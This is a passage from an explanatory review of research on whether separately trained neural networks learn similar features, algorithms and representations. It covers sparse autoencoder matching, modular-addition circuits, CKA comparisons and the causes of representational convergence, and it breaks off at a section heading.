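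Two equally good autoencoders can learn different latents. Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle, and the autoencoder has three latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Its error is lowest when the three directions are evenly spaced, for example at 0°, 120° and 240°. Directions at 60°, 180° and 300° give exactly the same error. Each latent in one solution has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest partner in the other, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7, yet both sets span the same plane. Earlier studies found that features for the months form a circle like this in the language models GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

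### Comparing features between networks

Two separate networks have different activation spaces, so cosine similarity can't meaningfully compare a direction in one with a direction in the other. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore matched sparse autoencoder latents by what activates them. They ran the same text through two language models and paired each latent in one with the latent in the other whose activations correlated best with it. They then tested whether the paired latents are arranged similarly in the two models by comparing their decoder vectors using SVCCA and RSA, which usually compare how networks arrange inputs rather than features.

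The SVCCA score between features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairing. So the features had related arrangements in the two models, but the distances between features matched much less closely than the subspaces they span.

These scores describe only selected features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five most activating tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. Typically, 20% of the pairs remained. The comparison with random pairs shows that the correct pairing matters for these features, but it cannot show how much of the whole feature space the models share.

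In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of 6,144 latents for three vision models together, instead of matching latents afterwards. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with text) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors for every latent. At each step, the autoencoder encodes one model's activations and is trained to reconstruct the activations of all three from the resulting latents. A latent is therefore most useful if it stands for something that all three models encode.

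The latents obtained from one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others. Over 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models. That doesn't show that they represent the same feature in each model, because a latent could be active on different pictures for each one. Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a latent was active for all three models at the same place in the same picture. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened in 50–80% of the cases in which one model activated them, and the share was lower for less important latents.

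They conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. The correlation between a latent's importance and the number of times all three models activated it together was 0.63. But they measured importance by a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction, which is larger for latents that are active more often. These latents also have more chances to be active in all three models, so part of the correlation may come from frequency alone.

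Some latents were active almost exclusively for one model. Those specific to DINOv2 responded to perspective lines that meet in the distance, to tilted views, and to the top faces of boxes. Some specific to SigLIP responded both to a thing and to its written name. Thasarathan and colleagues link DINOv2's features to its training, which rewards it for producing similar vectors for different crops of the same picture. If they are right, the objective helps explain why these networks differ, but the models were also trained on different data.

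### Do the networks differ, or only the decompositions?

When a feature found in one network has no match in another, the second network may lack it, or the autoencoder may have missed it. Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained on a single network and found that over half of the latents still failed to match, so the second explanation is plausible in a large share of cases.

Thasarathan and colleagues compared their joint latents with those of an ordinary autoencoder trained on each model alone. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, 38% of the joint latents had a match in the autoencoder for the ImageNet classifier, 26% in the one for DINOv2 and 23% in the one for SigLIP. They take the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model might also differ in many of their latents, so the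 comparison needs their overlap as a baseline.

Lan and colleagues saw a similar effect in experiments on small Pythia models. With autoencoders they trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only 2–4% of feature pairs passed their filters, compared with 20–30% for published autoencoders, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens. They attribute the difference to the quality of the autoencoders, so a low rate of matching features can come from the autoencoders rather than the networks being compared.

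Several controls can separate the two explanations:

- **Different seeds on one network.** Researchers train several autoencoders on each network and count the matches within it. If two networks match each other as well as each matches itself, there is no sign that their features differ. Both counts have to use the same rule, such as correlated activations, because directions are comparable only within one network.
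- **Independent starting points.** Two autoencoders that start from the same vectors may end up alike for that reason.
- **Untrained networks.** Autoencoders also find interpretable features in transformers with random weights, though mostly simple ones that respond to a single token. Matches of this kind may come from the text and not from anything the networks learned.
- **Groups of features.** Two sets of latents can span the same subspace even if their members don't match, as with the circle.

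Researchers applied several of these controls in 2026, mostly to a single network or to two versions of one. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared language models before and after pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. Two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds matched on only 1.1–3.9% of their features. When few weights were removed, autoencoders trained on the original and pruned models matched on 50–80%. This gap probably arose because the comparisons between models used the same seed for both autoencoders.

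*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found the same problem in a type of autoencoder designed to be stable. These autoencoders start from the centres of clusters in the data, and both runs used the same centres, so they were alike before training began. Ordinary autoencoders that start from random points do become more alike during training, which is evidence that the data pull them towards similar solutions. Paulo and Belrose similarly warn that the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a published collection, all share one random seed.

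Part of the instability may also come from the design of autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that a latent's encoder and decoder vectors are free to differ, which gives training more ways to reach a similar result. This freedom comes from the autoencoder and is unrelated to what the network contains.

The control for groups of features gives the clearest positive result. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents that rarely reappeared with another seed were still concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. The researchers also built a toy model with known features, in which autoencoders recovered the right subspace but divided it differently each time. When they combined the latents that recurred across several runs and trained briefly again, they got a more stable set that reconstructed the activations equally well.

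Li and colleagues had found something similar in the early layers of image networks, where small groups of neurons covered similar subspaces even though the individual neurons differed. But they compared separately trained networks, while the autoencoder study compared several decompositions of one network, so it does not show that a second network would contain the same subspaces. Testing that would require training several autoencoders on each of several networks and checking whether the subspaces that recur within one network also recur in the others.

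## Do separately trained networks share algorithms and generalise alike?

Two networks can encode the same features but combine them differently to reach an answer. To compare their algorithms, meaning the steps from input to output, researchers have to work out what the weights do, which they can do in detail mainly for small networks on simple tasks. On the best-studied task, addition with remainders, most networks that researchers have examined follow the same general plan but differ in the details. For larger networks, researchers often compare responses to unfamiliar inputs instead. Networks with almost equal test scores can respond very differently to such inputs.

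### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo 12 is the arithmetic of a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers a and b modulo 59. Each number enters the network as a learned vector, its embedding. Training often places the 59 embeddings on a circle:

E<sub>a</sub> = (cos(2πka/59), sin(2πka/59))

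The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. With k = 1, the numbers go round in order. With k = 17, each number is 17 places after the previous one, so the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52. With k = 3, they are 20 and 39. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to add two numbers represented as points on a circle. Both are easier to follow with 12 numbers and k = 1, which puts 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°.

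The "clock" algorithm adds the angles, which gives 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. The network has only the coordinates of the points, so it has to multiply them:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15°. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15°, and that of 5 and 8 is directly opposite, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the closest line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. This takes absolute values rather than multiplication, and neurons that replace negative totals with zero can easily compute them.

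The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but on the circle with k = 1, two numbers that are 29 apart have a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre. On a second circle, with k = 17, the midpoint of the same two numbers is 0.44 from the centre, so the network can use that circle to find the answer.

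This weakness helps to tell the algorithms apart. In the pizza algorithm, the strength of the correct output is proportional to |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, whereas in the clock algorithm it does not depend on a − b. Normal attention combines information from different tokens using weights computed from the input. Zhong and colleagues tested a transformer without it. When they kept only one of this network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three, while a standard transformer was still 100% accurate with three.

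### Architecture selects the algorithm

Attention lets a network multiply quantities that depend on its inputs, which the clock algorithm requires. To test whether this determines the choice, Zhong and colleagues replaced the table of attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where every entry of J is 1. A network with α = 1 has normal attention, and one with α = 0 treats all tokens alike. They trained one-layer transformers with many values of α and different widths. By their measures, networks with low α used the pizza algorithm and networks with high α used the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to higher α in wider networks, perhaps because extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention. The objective and the task were the same throughout, so the architecture must account for the switch.

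These results leave out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. The others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### Did any network use the clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that clock and pizza networks do essentially the same thing. They examined the first layer of neurons after attention and grouped the neurons by frequency. Before negative totals become zero, each neuron's value is close to

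cos(2πka/59 + φ<sub>L</sub>) + cos(2πkb/59 + φ<sub>R</sub>)

where φ<sub>L</sub> and φ<sub>R</sub> are the neuron's own shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group's values for all pairs of numbers form a flat disc, just like the midpoints in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are independent, the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. They prove that neurons of this form, with shifts distributed in the same way for both inputs, cannot produce the clock's circle of summed angles.

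Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then analysed a pizza network and a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the group of neurons they examined formed a disc, and two principal components explained over 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, with almost the same distribution of shifts whether or not the network had normal attention. Moisescu-Pareja's team concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

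This is good evidence that the first layers agree, but the rest of the calculation could still differ. Zhong and colleagues scored how little the strength of the correct output depends on the difference between a and b, from 0 (it depends only on the difference) to 1 (it doesn't depend on the difference at all). Their pizza example scored 0.17 and their clock example 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared deeper layers by counting holes (a circle has one and a disc has none). This method ignores distances, so it might miss the kind of difference found between the pizza and clock examples.

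They also found that a network learns a torus in its first layer, rather than a disc, if it receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. They count the torus as the same kind of structure because a linear projection turns it into the disc. But the projection discards information about which number came first, so no invertible linear map relates the two. The CKA between an ideal disc and an ideal torus with the same frequency is 0.71.

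### One plan for many networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers all these variants. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem about remainders into smaller ones. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number is 10. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder.

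The exact method does not work for 59, which is prime, but a network can approximate it. Neurons for one circle narrow the answer down to numbers that lie close together on that circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Suppose the correct answer is 0, which scores 1 on each circle. On the circle with k = 17, the wrong answer 7 is right next to 0 and scores almost as high, at 0.99. On the circle with k = 3, the two are 128° apart, and 7 scores −0.62. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for 0 and 0.38 for 7.

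A network needs surprisingly few circles. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are random, the correct answer's total beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided the number of circles m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five circles are enough. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

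McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, on prime and composite moduli. First-layer neurons were usually close to simple waves of the form above. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy unchanged across a wide range of training settings, although the deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

The number of frequencies a network learns depends strongly on its architecture. With a modulus of 59, networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all 29 possible frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

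### Beyond addition

Addition modulo 59 is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group, S<sub>5</sub>, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine two operations from a group and proposed that they do so in three steps:

1. Turn the operations a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), from a system in which multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations.
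2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c is the correct answer.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure is the clock algorithm. S<sub>5</sub> has several such systems, with matrices of different sizes. In one network trained on S<sub>5</sub>, two systems explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs, and removing the rest did not increase the loss. Removing the product matrices of the larger system from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

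Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of structure in networks trained on seven groups, with and without attention. But in 50 runs on S<sub>5</sub> that differed only in their seed, the networks learned different systems of matrices and different numbers of them. The researchers call this weak universality. Strong universality would require every network to learn the same features and circuits. Networks also learned one system of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another that performs better for the same total size of weights. So one could not have predicted this pattern from the training objective, even with weight decay included.

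*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives a different account of networks trained on rearrangements. McCracken and colleagues summarise it as showing that these networks use cosets when trained under the same conditions as in the earlier study. One coset in S<sub>5</sub> contains the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 3. If one rearrangement moves an object from place 1 to place 3, and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, together they move the object from place 1 to place 5. With enough facts of this kind, a network can identify the answer without general matrix multiplication.

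The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they predict many of the same activations. A record of where each object moves is a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones. Removing the part that is the same for every rearrangement leaves one of the matrix systems Chughtai and colleagues found most often, so neurons that respond to these cosets would pass a test for that system. The accounts differ mainly on how networks compute with this information. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but their experiments cover only modular addition.

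### How coarse must the description be?

Whether networks that add modulo a number share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Level of description | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Which frequencies they use | No, these can change with the seed |
| How many frequencies they use | Only roughly, and it depends on the architecture |
| The shape of the first hidden layer for one frequency | A disc or a torus, depending on how the embeddings enter |
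| Combining several circles to single out the answer | Yes, in most networks that researchers have analysed |

The networks can learn different frequencies because the full addition table does not favour one over another. If we multiply every number by the same factor modulo 59, correct sums remain correct, but the numbers change places on the circle. With a suitable factor, this turns a circle with k = 17 into one with k = 3. An objective computed from the table can therefore determine the circles at best up to such a renumbering. The usual similarity measures do not allow for this, so two networks that each use one circle, with different frequencies, can have a CKA of 0 between their embeddings even if they follow the same algorithm.

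The differences among networks trained on S<sub>5</sub> go further. Their solutions differ in kind, because no renumbering of the rearrangements turns one of S<sub>5</sub>'s matrix systems into another.

Almost any two successful networks match under a loose enough description, since all of them add correctly. A coarse description is therefore useful only if it also rules something out. The one by McCracken and colleagues rules out a plain lookup table and predicts how the number of frequencies grows, but predicting how a network fails requires a finer description. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in each of their example networks, the pizza network failed completely at certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

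### Equal test scores, different rules

Researchers can check a network's answers for all 3,481 pairs of numbers in addition modulo 59, but they cannot test a language model on every sentence. Language models that agree on a test set may still have learned different rules.

In a classic example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with one trained BERT model and trained 100 copies of it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed used for this further training. Ding and colleagues later used these networks to test similarity measures. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

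McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks for shared words will conclude that it does. Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the networks. The researchers suggest that the loss has many minima that a network with weak inductive biases is equally likely to reach.

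Later work supports this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. The paper also cites a 2022 finding that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, so a path between them passes through weights with higher loss. This fits Cao and Yamins' picture of a landscape with several distant peaks.

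*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term underspecification for the general problem that several different solutions can do equally well in training and testing. BERT is small and old by today's standards, so current models may vary less. But models of any size can have this problem if the training and test data contain too few cases where the competing rules give different answers.

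### Similar representations, different reasoning?

*Convergence Without Understanding* tests whether newer language models that represent problems alike also solve them alike. The study compared 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus two with 70 and 72 billion to check the effect of size. The models answered 800 questions, split equally among mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each question and used CKA to compare every pair of models.

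Representations were more alike for questions that most models got wrong. CKA was 0.897 for questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 for questions that at least ten did. One might expect the opposite if networks converge because they represent reality correctly. The researchers suggest that on hard questions models spread their attention over the whole text, so they all mix in much the same information, but their evidence is only a correlation.

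The pattern also depends on the subject:

| Subject | CKA for hard questions minus CKA for easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Popular misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The researchers propose that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed at it must work alike, while other subjects allow more ways of reasoning. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The explanation fits Cao and Yamins' view that tighter constraints leave fewer solutions, but the networks that add modulo 59 differ even though their task is simple arithmetic.

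The researchers also compared models at different depths. They divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that different models encode a question in similar ways but produce an answer in different ways. However, a classifier's success at a layer does not show that the model has computed its answer by then, and the activations all come from before the model writes its first word. Another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

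The third test was of whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict from one model's activations whether its answers were correct was 66% accurate when applied to another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate, so little information carried over. Removing the directions that such classifiers relied on changed only 1.5% of a model's answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of questions. The researchers infer that models share information about correctness without using it. But a direction can indicate that a question is easy without playing any part in answering it, so removing it need not affect the model's reasoning.

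None of these tests compares the steps two models take to reach an answer, which is the aim of the modular addition studies. The results are evidence that similar representations of a question do not guarantee similar later processing, but they do not establish that the models reason differently.

### When must machines that behave alike share structure?

The BERT copies behaved differently outside the test set, so internal differences between them are unsurprising. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) instead considers transducers that behave nearly the same on all input sequences. A transducer is an abstract machine with hidden states. At each step it takes an action as input, produces an output and may change state, according to given probabilities.

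In one of his examples, a two-state machine alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while it receives the action "continue", and pauses for a step when it receives "stay". A four-state machine can do the same. Merging its states in pairs produces the smaller machine, so the two share a structure even though the larger one has redundant states.

Earlier work had shown that ordinary transducers with the same behaviour cannot always be reduced to the same smallest machine, because a behaviour can have several. Separately trained networks that contain such transducers therefore may not share a smallest machine, even if the transducers behave identically. Cifuentes proves that allowing small errors does not solve this, because some simple behaviours have machines that cannot be mapped onto each other even approximately.

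He gets a positive result for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and which may use negative numbers in place of probabilities. If a behaviour has a smallest linear transducer of finite size, then the smallest linear transducers for all sufficiently similar behaviours map onto it approximately, with an error at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds, under mild conditions, for predictive transducers, in which the current state, the action and the output together determine the next state.

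Cifuentes presents this as theoretical support for the platonic representation hypothesis, assuming that networks contain these kinds of machines. He cites experiments that found something like predictive transducers in trained networks, but knows of none that looked for linear ones. The linear result also applies only to the smallest machines, whereas a trained network may contain redundant structure, as the linear networks of Braun and colleagues can.

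## What causes the similarity?

Similar representations are evidence about the training objective only if the networks have little else in common. But networks often share training data and a general design, and some share their starting weights. Researchers have therefore proposed several causes of the similarity and tried to vary them one at a time.

### Three proposed pressures

Huh and colleagues describe training as a search through all the networks f that an architecture allows. The search looks for the network that minimises

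average loss L(f, x) over the training data + R(f)

where R is an optional penalty, such as weight decay. They propose three reasons why this search could lead different networks to similar representations, and each reason concerns a different part of the description.

One reason is that each additional task rules out some representations. The two small networks that compare pixels are an example. Network A gives the all-black and all-white images identical activations, so it could not also output the number of white pixels. Network B could, because its first neuron adds up the pixels. But B gives the two mixed images identical activations, so it could not output whether the left pixel is white. A network that does all three tasks must give all four images different activations. The distances between those activations can still vary, so even three tasks do not determine the kernel.

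Cao and Yamins' contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them are more likely to be similar. Huh and colleagues add that some objectives contain many tasks. Predicting the next word of any web page, for example, requires grammar, facts and some arithmetic.

Another reason is capacity. Two networks that are too small to represent the best solution may learn different approximations of it. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, so their representations should be more similar. This assumes that there is one best representation, or that different objectives have similar ones. If many representations are equally good, as in the linear networks P and Q, extra capacity does not determine which one a network learns.

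A larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which could make large networks differ more from one another. Huh and colleagues respond that deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that this tendency grows stronger with size.

Only the pressure from tasks directly concerns the objective, and it concerns the data just as much, because a new task usually comes with new examples or labels. Capacity is a property of the architecture. The preference for simplicity is part of the objective only when it comes from a penalty in the loss. It can't explain the agreement between deep linear networks, where different solutions compute the same function and the optimiser determines which one the network learns.

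### When a hard task leaves few solutions

*Contravariance Theory* turns part of Cao and Yamins' principle into theorems. It measures a task's difficulty by m(ε), the smallest number of neurons that a layer in a given architecture must use to bring the loss down to ε. If a neuron replaces negative totals with zero, it counts as used when its total is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. The neuron in network B that adds the two pixels never has a negative total, so it does not count as used.

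The first theorem concerns two networks whose activations match up to a linear map and a constant at two adjacent layers. At the earlier of these layers, every used neuron in one network must then have a counterpart in the other, up to scale. If the first network has d neurons in that layer and a loss of at most ε, then

share of neurons with a counterpart ≥ m(ε) / d

This works because a used neuron bends the network's response where its total input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove a bend. If the two networks' neurons bent the response in different places, the next layers could not match.

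A second group of theorems covers networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with as few neurons as possible. If two such networks match up to a linear map at the last layer, they also match at every earlier layer. This can fail when the conditions aren't met. Networks A and B, for example, have the same outputs on all four images, but no linear map relates their hidden layers.

In networks that meet these conditions, the task and the architecture together fix the internal structure, down to individual neurons. But large networks usually have far more neurons than they need. If a task requires 50 neurons and the layer has 1,000, the first theorem guarantees counterparts for only 5% of them. Nobody knows m(ε) for a task like predicting web text, so we can't say how much the theorems guarantee for a language model.

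### Does the objective matter more than architecture and data?

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compares 64 vision models on 23 collections of images. The researchers calculated CKA for every pair of models on each collection, then correlated the scores from one collection with those from another to see whether the same pairs were the most similar on both. If three pairs score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on photographs of flowers and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on medical images, the correlation is 1, even though each pair scores 0.3 higher on the medical images.

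The average correlation was 0.76. It was highest among models trained on images without labels or captions, and lowest between classifiers and models trained to match images with text. Architecture made little difference, and model size mattered less than the objective. The researchers suggest that networks trained with labels or captions learn particular categories, which are of little use for images outside them.

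The effect of the objective is hard to separate from the effect of the data in these models. Only the models trained on both images and text used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a classifier. The researchers acknowledge this overlap. Their main result concerns how stable the pattern of similarities is, not how similar the models are.

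### Which dimensions do 162 vision models share?

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what kinds of content recur across models. They proceeded as follows:

1. Give each of 162 models the same 22,248 photographs of objects and compute the similarity of every pair of photographs.
2. Approximate each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more, so one dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things.
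3. Match each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model.
4. Average a dimension's agreement with its 161 partners, after correcting for chance. The result is its universality.

Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the decomposition on a single model gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were well below the highest score that could be expected. People who looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension recognised a common kind of object in 80% of the most universal dimensions, but saw no pattern in 78% of the least universal ones.

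Mahner and colleagues then averaged universality over each model's 50 dimensions and compared models that differed mainly in one respect:

| Factor | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers of four types | No significant difference |
| Objective | 23 networks with the same architecture and images but different visual tasks | Significant, with the type of task accounting for about 60% of the variance |
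| Objective | 9 transformers trained on the same collection, with or without its captions | No significant difference, though the estimated effect was 38% of the variance |
| Data | 12 models trained on a smaller or larger version of ImageNet | No significant difference |
| Data | 7 versions of CLIP trained on different web collections | Less variation than among seven randomly chosen models |
| Size | All 162 models | Correlation of 0.08 |
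| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 models | Correlation of −0.04 |

They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. This understates the role of the training objective, which had a large effect in the comparison that held both architecture and images constant. In that comparison, networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than networks trained on tasks such as removing noise from an image. The other comparisons of objectives involved only nine or ten models, too few to rule out a substantial effect.

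An average over all models can also hide a factor's effect. Suppose the models split into two equally large groups, and all the models in each group shared a set of dimensions that the other group lacked. Both groups would have the same average universality, so the factor that divided them would seem to have no effect, even though it determined which models matched.

Untrained networks scored close to zero, so a shared architecture is not enough to produce these dimensions. Mahner and colleagues think the dimensions may reflect the visual world itself, because models with more universal dimensions also predicted recordings from the visual cortex of macaques better, with a correlation of 0.74. But human choices could also account for part of the agreement, since people take the photographs, put objects in the middle of them and decide which categories to name. When researchers trained nine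 of the models further to match human judgements of similarity, universality rose in eight.

### Varying the overlap between two networks

Published models differ in many ways at once. To avoid this, Li, Vu and colleagues trained their own pairs of small networks, using the same architecture for both networks in each pair (*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, 2025).

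In one experiment, networks trained on the same kind of data had anywhere from none to all of their training examples in common. CKA rose steadily with this overlap in image classifiers and small language models, but the trend was weaker in a small network that learned to reconstruct images. Sharing examples therefore makes networks more alike, but similarity does not require it. Bansal and colleagues had already successfully stitched together networks that shared no training images.

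Another experiment kept the images the same and changed the labels. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit.

| Overlap between tasks | Labels for the first network | Labels for the second network | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Partial (one of three versions) | Shape and digit | Shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
| Full | Shape, digit and colour | Shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

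CKA rose again as the tasks overlapped more, but the labels also became more detailed. A network that has to distinguish 800 combinations must retain all three properties, whatever the other network learns, and this alone could raise the score. Comparing two networks that both learn only shapes would show how much of the rise comes from sharing a task.

Li, Vu and colleagues also measured the mutual information between CKA and each kind of overlap. It was 0.36 for shared examples, 0.57 for shared tasks, and 0.75 when both increased together. These figures come from different sets of images, so they don't establish that tasks matter more than data. They also measure how predictably CKA changes with overlap, rather than how much it changes.

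### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are trained on a wider range of data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take atomic positions as input, while others take a protein's sequence or a text string that describes a molecule.

Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model. On materials similar to those in the training data, representations also tended to be more similar between models trained on the same data. For example, the representations of a model with the eSEN architecture trained on the OMat24 dataset were more similar to those of a model with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to those of an eSEN model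 trained on another dataset.

On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, this pattern reversed, and models with the same architecture had the most similar representations. Almost all the models predicted these molecules' energies badly, and their representations were much alike and contained little information. A shared failure can therefore produce high similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* similarly reports that language models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong.

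The training objective also affected similarity in this study. Some architectures guarantee that rotating a molecule changes its predicted properties in the correct way. The Orb models have no such guarantee, but developers trained some of them with a penalty for getting this wrong. The representations in those versions closely matched those in the architectures with the guarantee, whereas the representations in versions without the penalty did not. Adding a term to the loss thus seems to have had much the same effect as constraining the architecture, although the Orb versions with and without the penalty also differ in how they compute forces.

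### Why the studies reach different answers

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things, and a factor can strongly affect one without affecting another. The 64-model study measures whether the same pairs of models stay similar when the images change. Mahner and colleagues measure how widely a model's dimensions recur, and Edamadaka and colleagues measure which models are closest to each other.

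How much a factor matters also depends on how much it varies in the sample. Both versions of ImageNet consist of photographs of ordinary objects, so swapping one for the other makes little difference. Crystals and small organic molecules have much less in common. Mahner and colleagues also found an effect of data in a more extreme case, where a network trained only on faces had a universality of 0.06, compared with about 0.10 for networks of the same kind trained on varied objects.

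Researchers also differ in what they count as part of the objective and what they count as data. Changing the labels from shapes to digits changes the task but not the loss formula, so one can describe it as a change of data or of objective. The same is true of changing the training pairs in JEPAs, which can alter a representation even when the loss and the texts stay the same. If labels count as data, the loss formula explains less of the similarity than these studies seem to imply.

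The two experiments that held both images and architecture constant show that what a network has to output affects its representation, but neither shows that the output requirement is enough to determine it.

### Models that are not independent

The argument from similarity also requires that networks reach their representations separately, which is doubtful for large language models. Li, Vu and colleagues note that developers trained GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi models on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM also learned from Wikipedia and books. Two models trained on many of the same pages may form similar representations because of what those pages have in common, including their errors and habits of phrasing.

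Some models also learn from other models. For example, Edamadaka and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek R1 "distilled onto Llama 8B", which means that its developers trained a Llama model to imitate R1. This model is therefore not independent of R1 or of other Llama models.

Shared design choices have a similar effect. If most developers adopt the same successful design, the models available for comparison will vary less than the full range of good solutions. Huh and colleagues attribute these shared choices partly to the available hardware and a preference for human-like systems.

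### Chatbots that give the same answers

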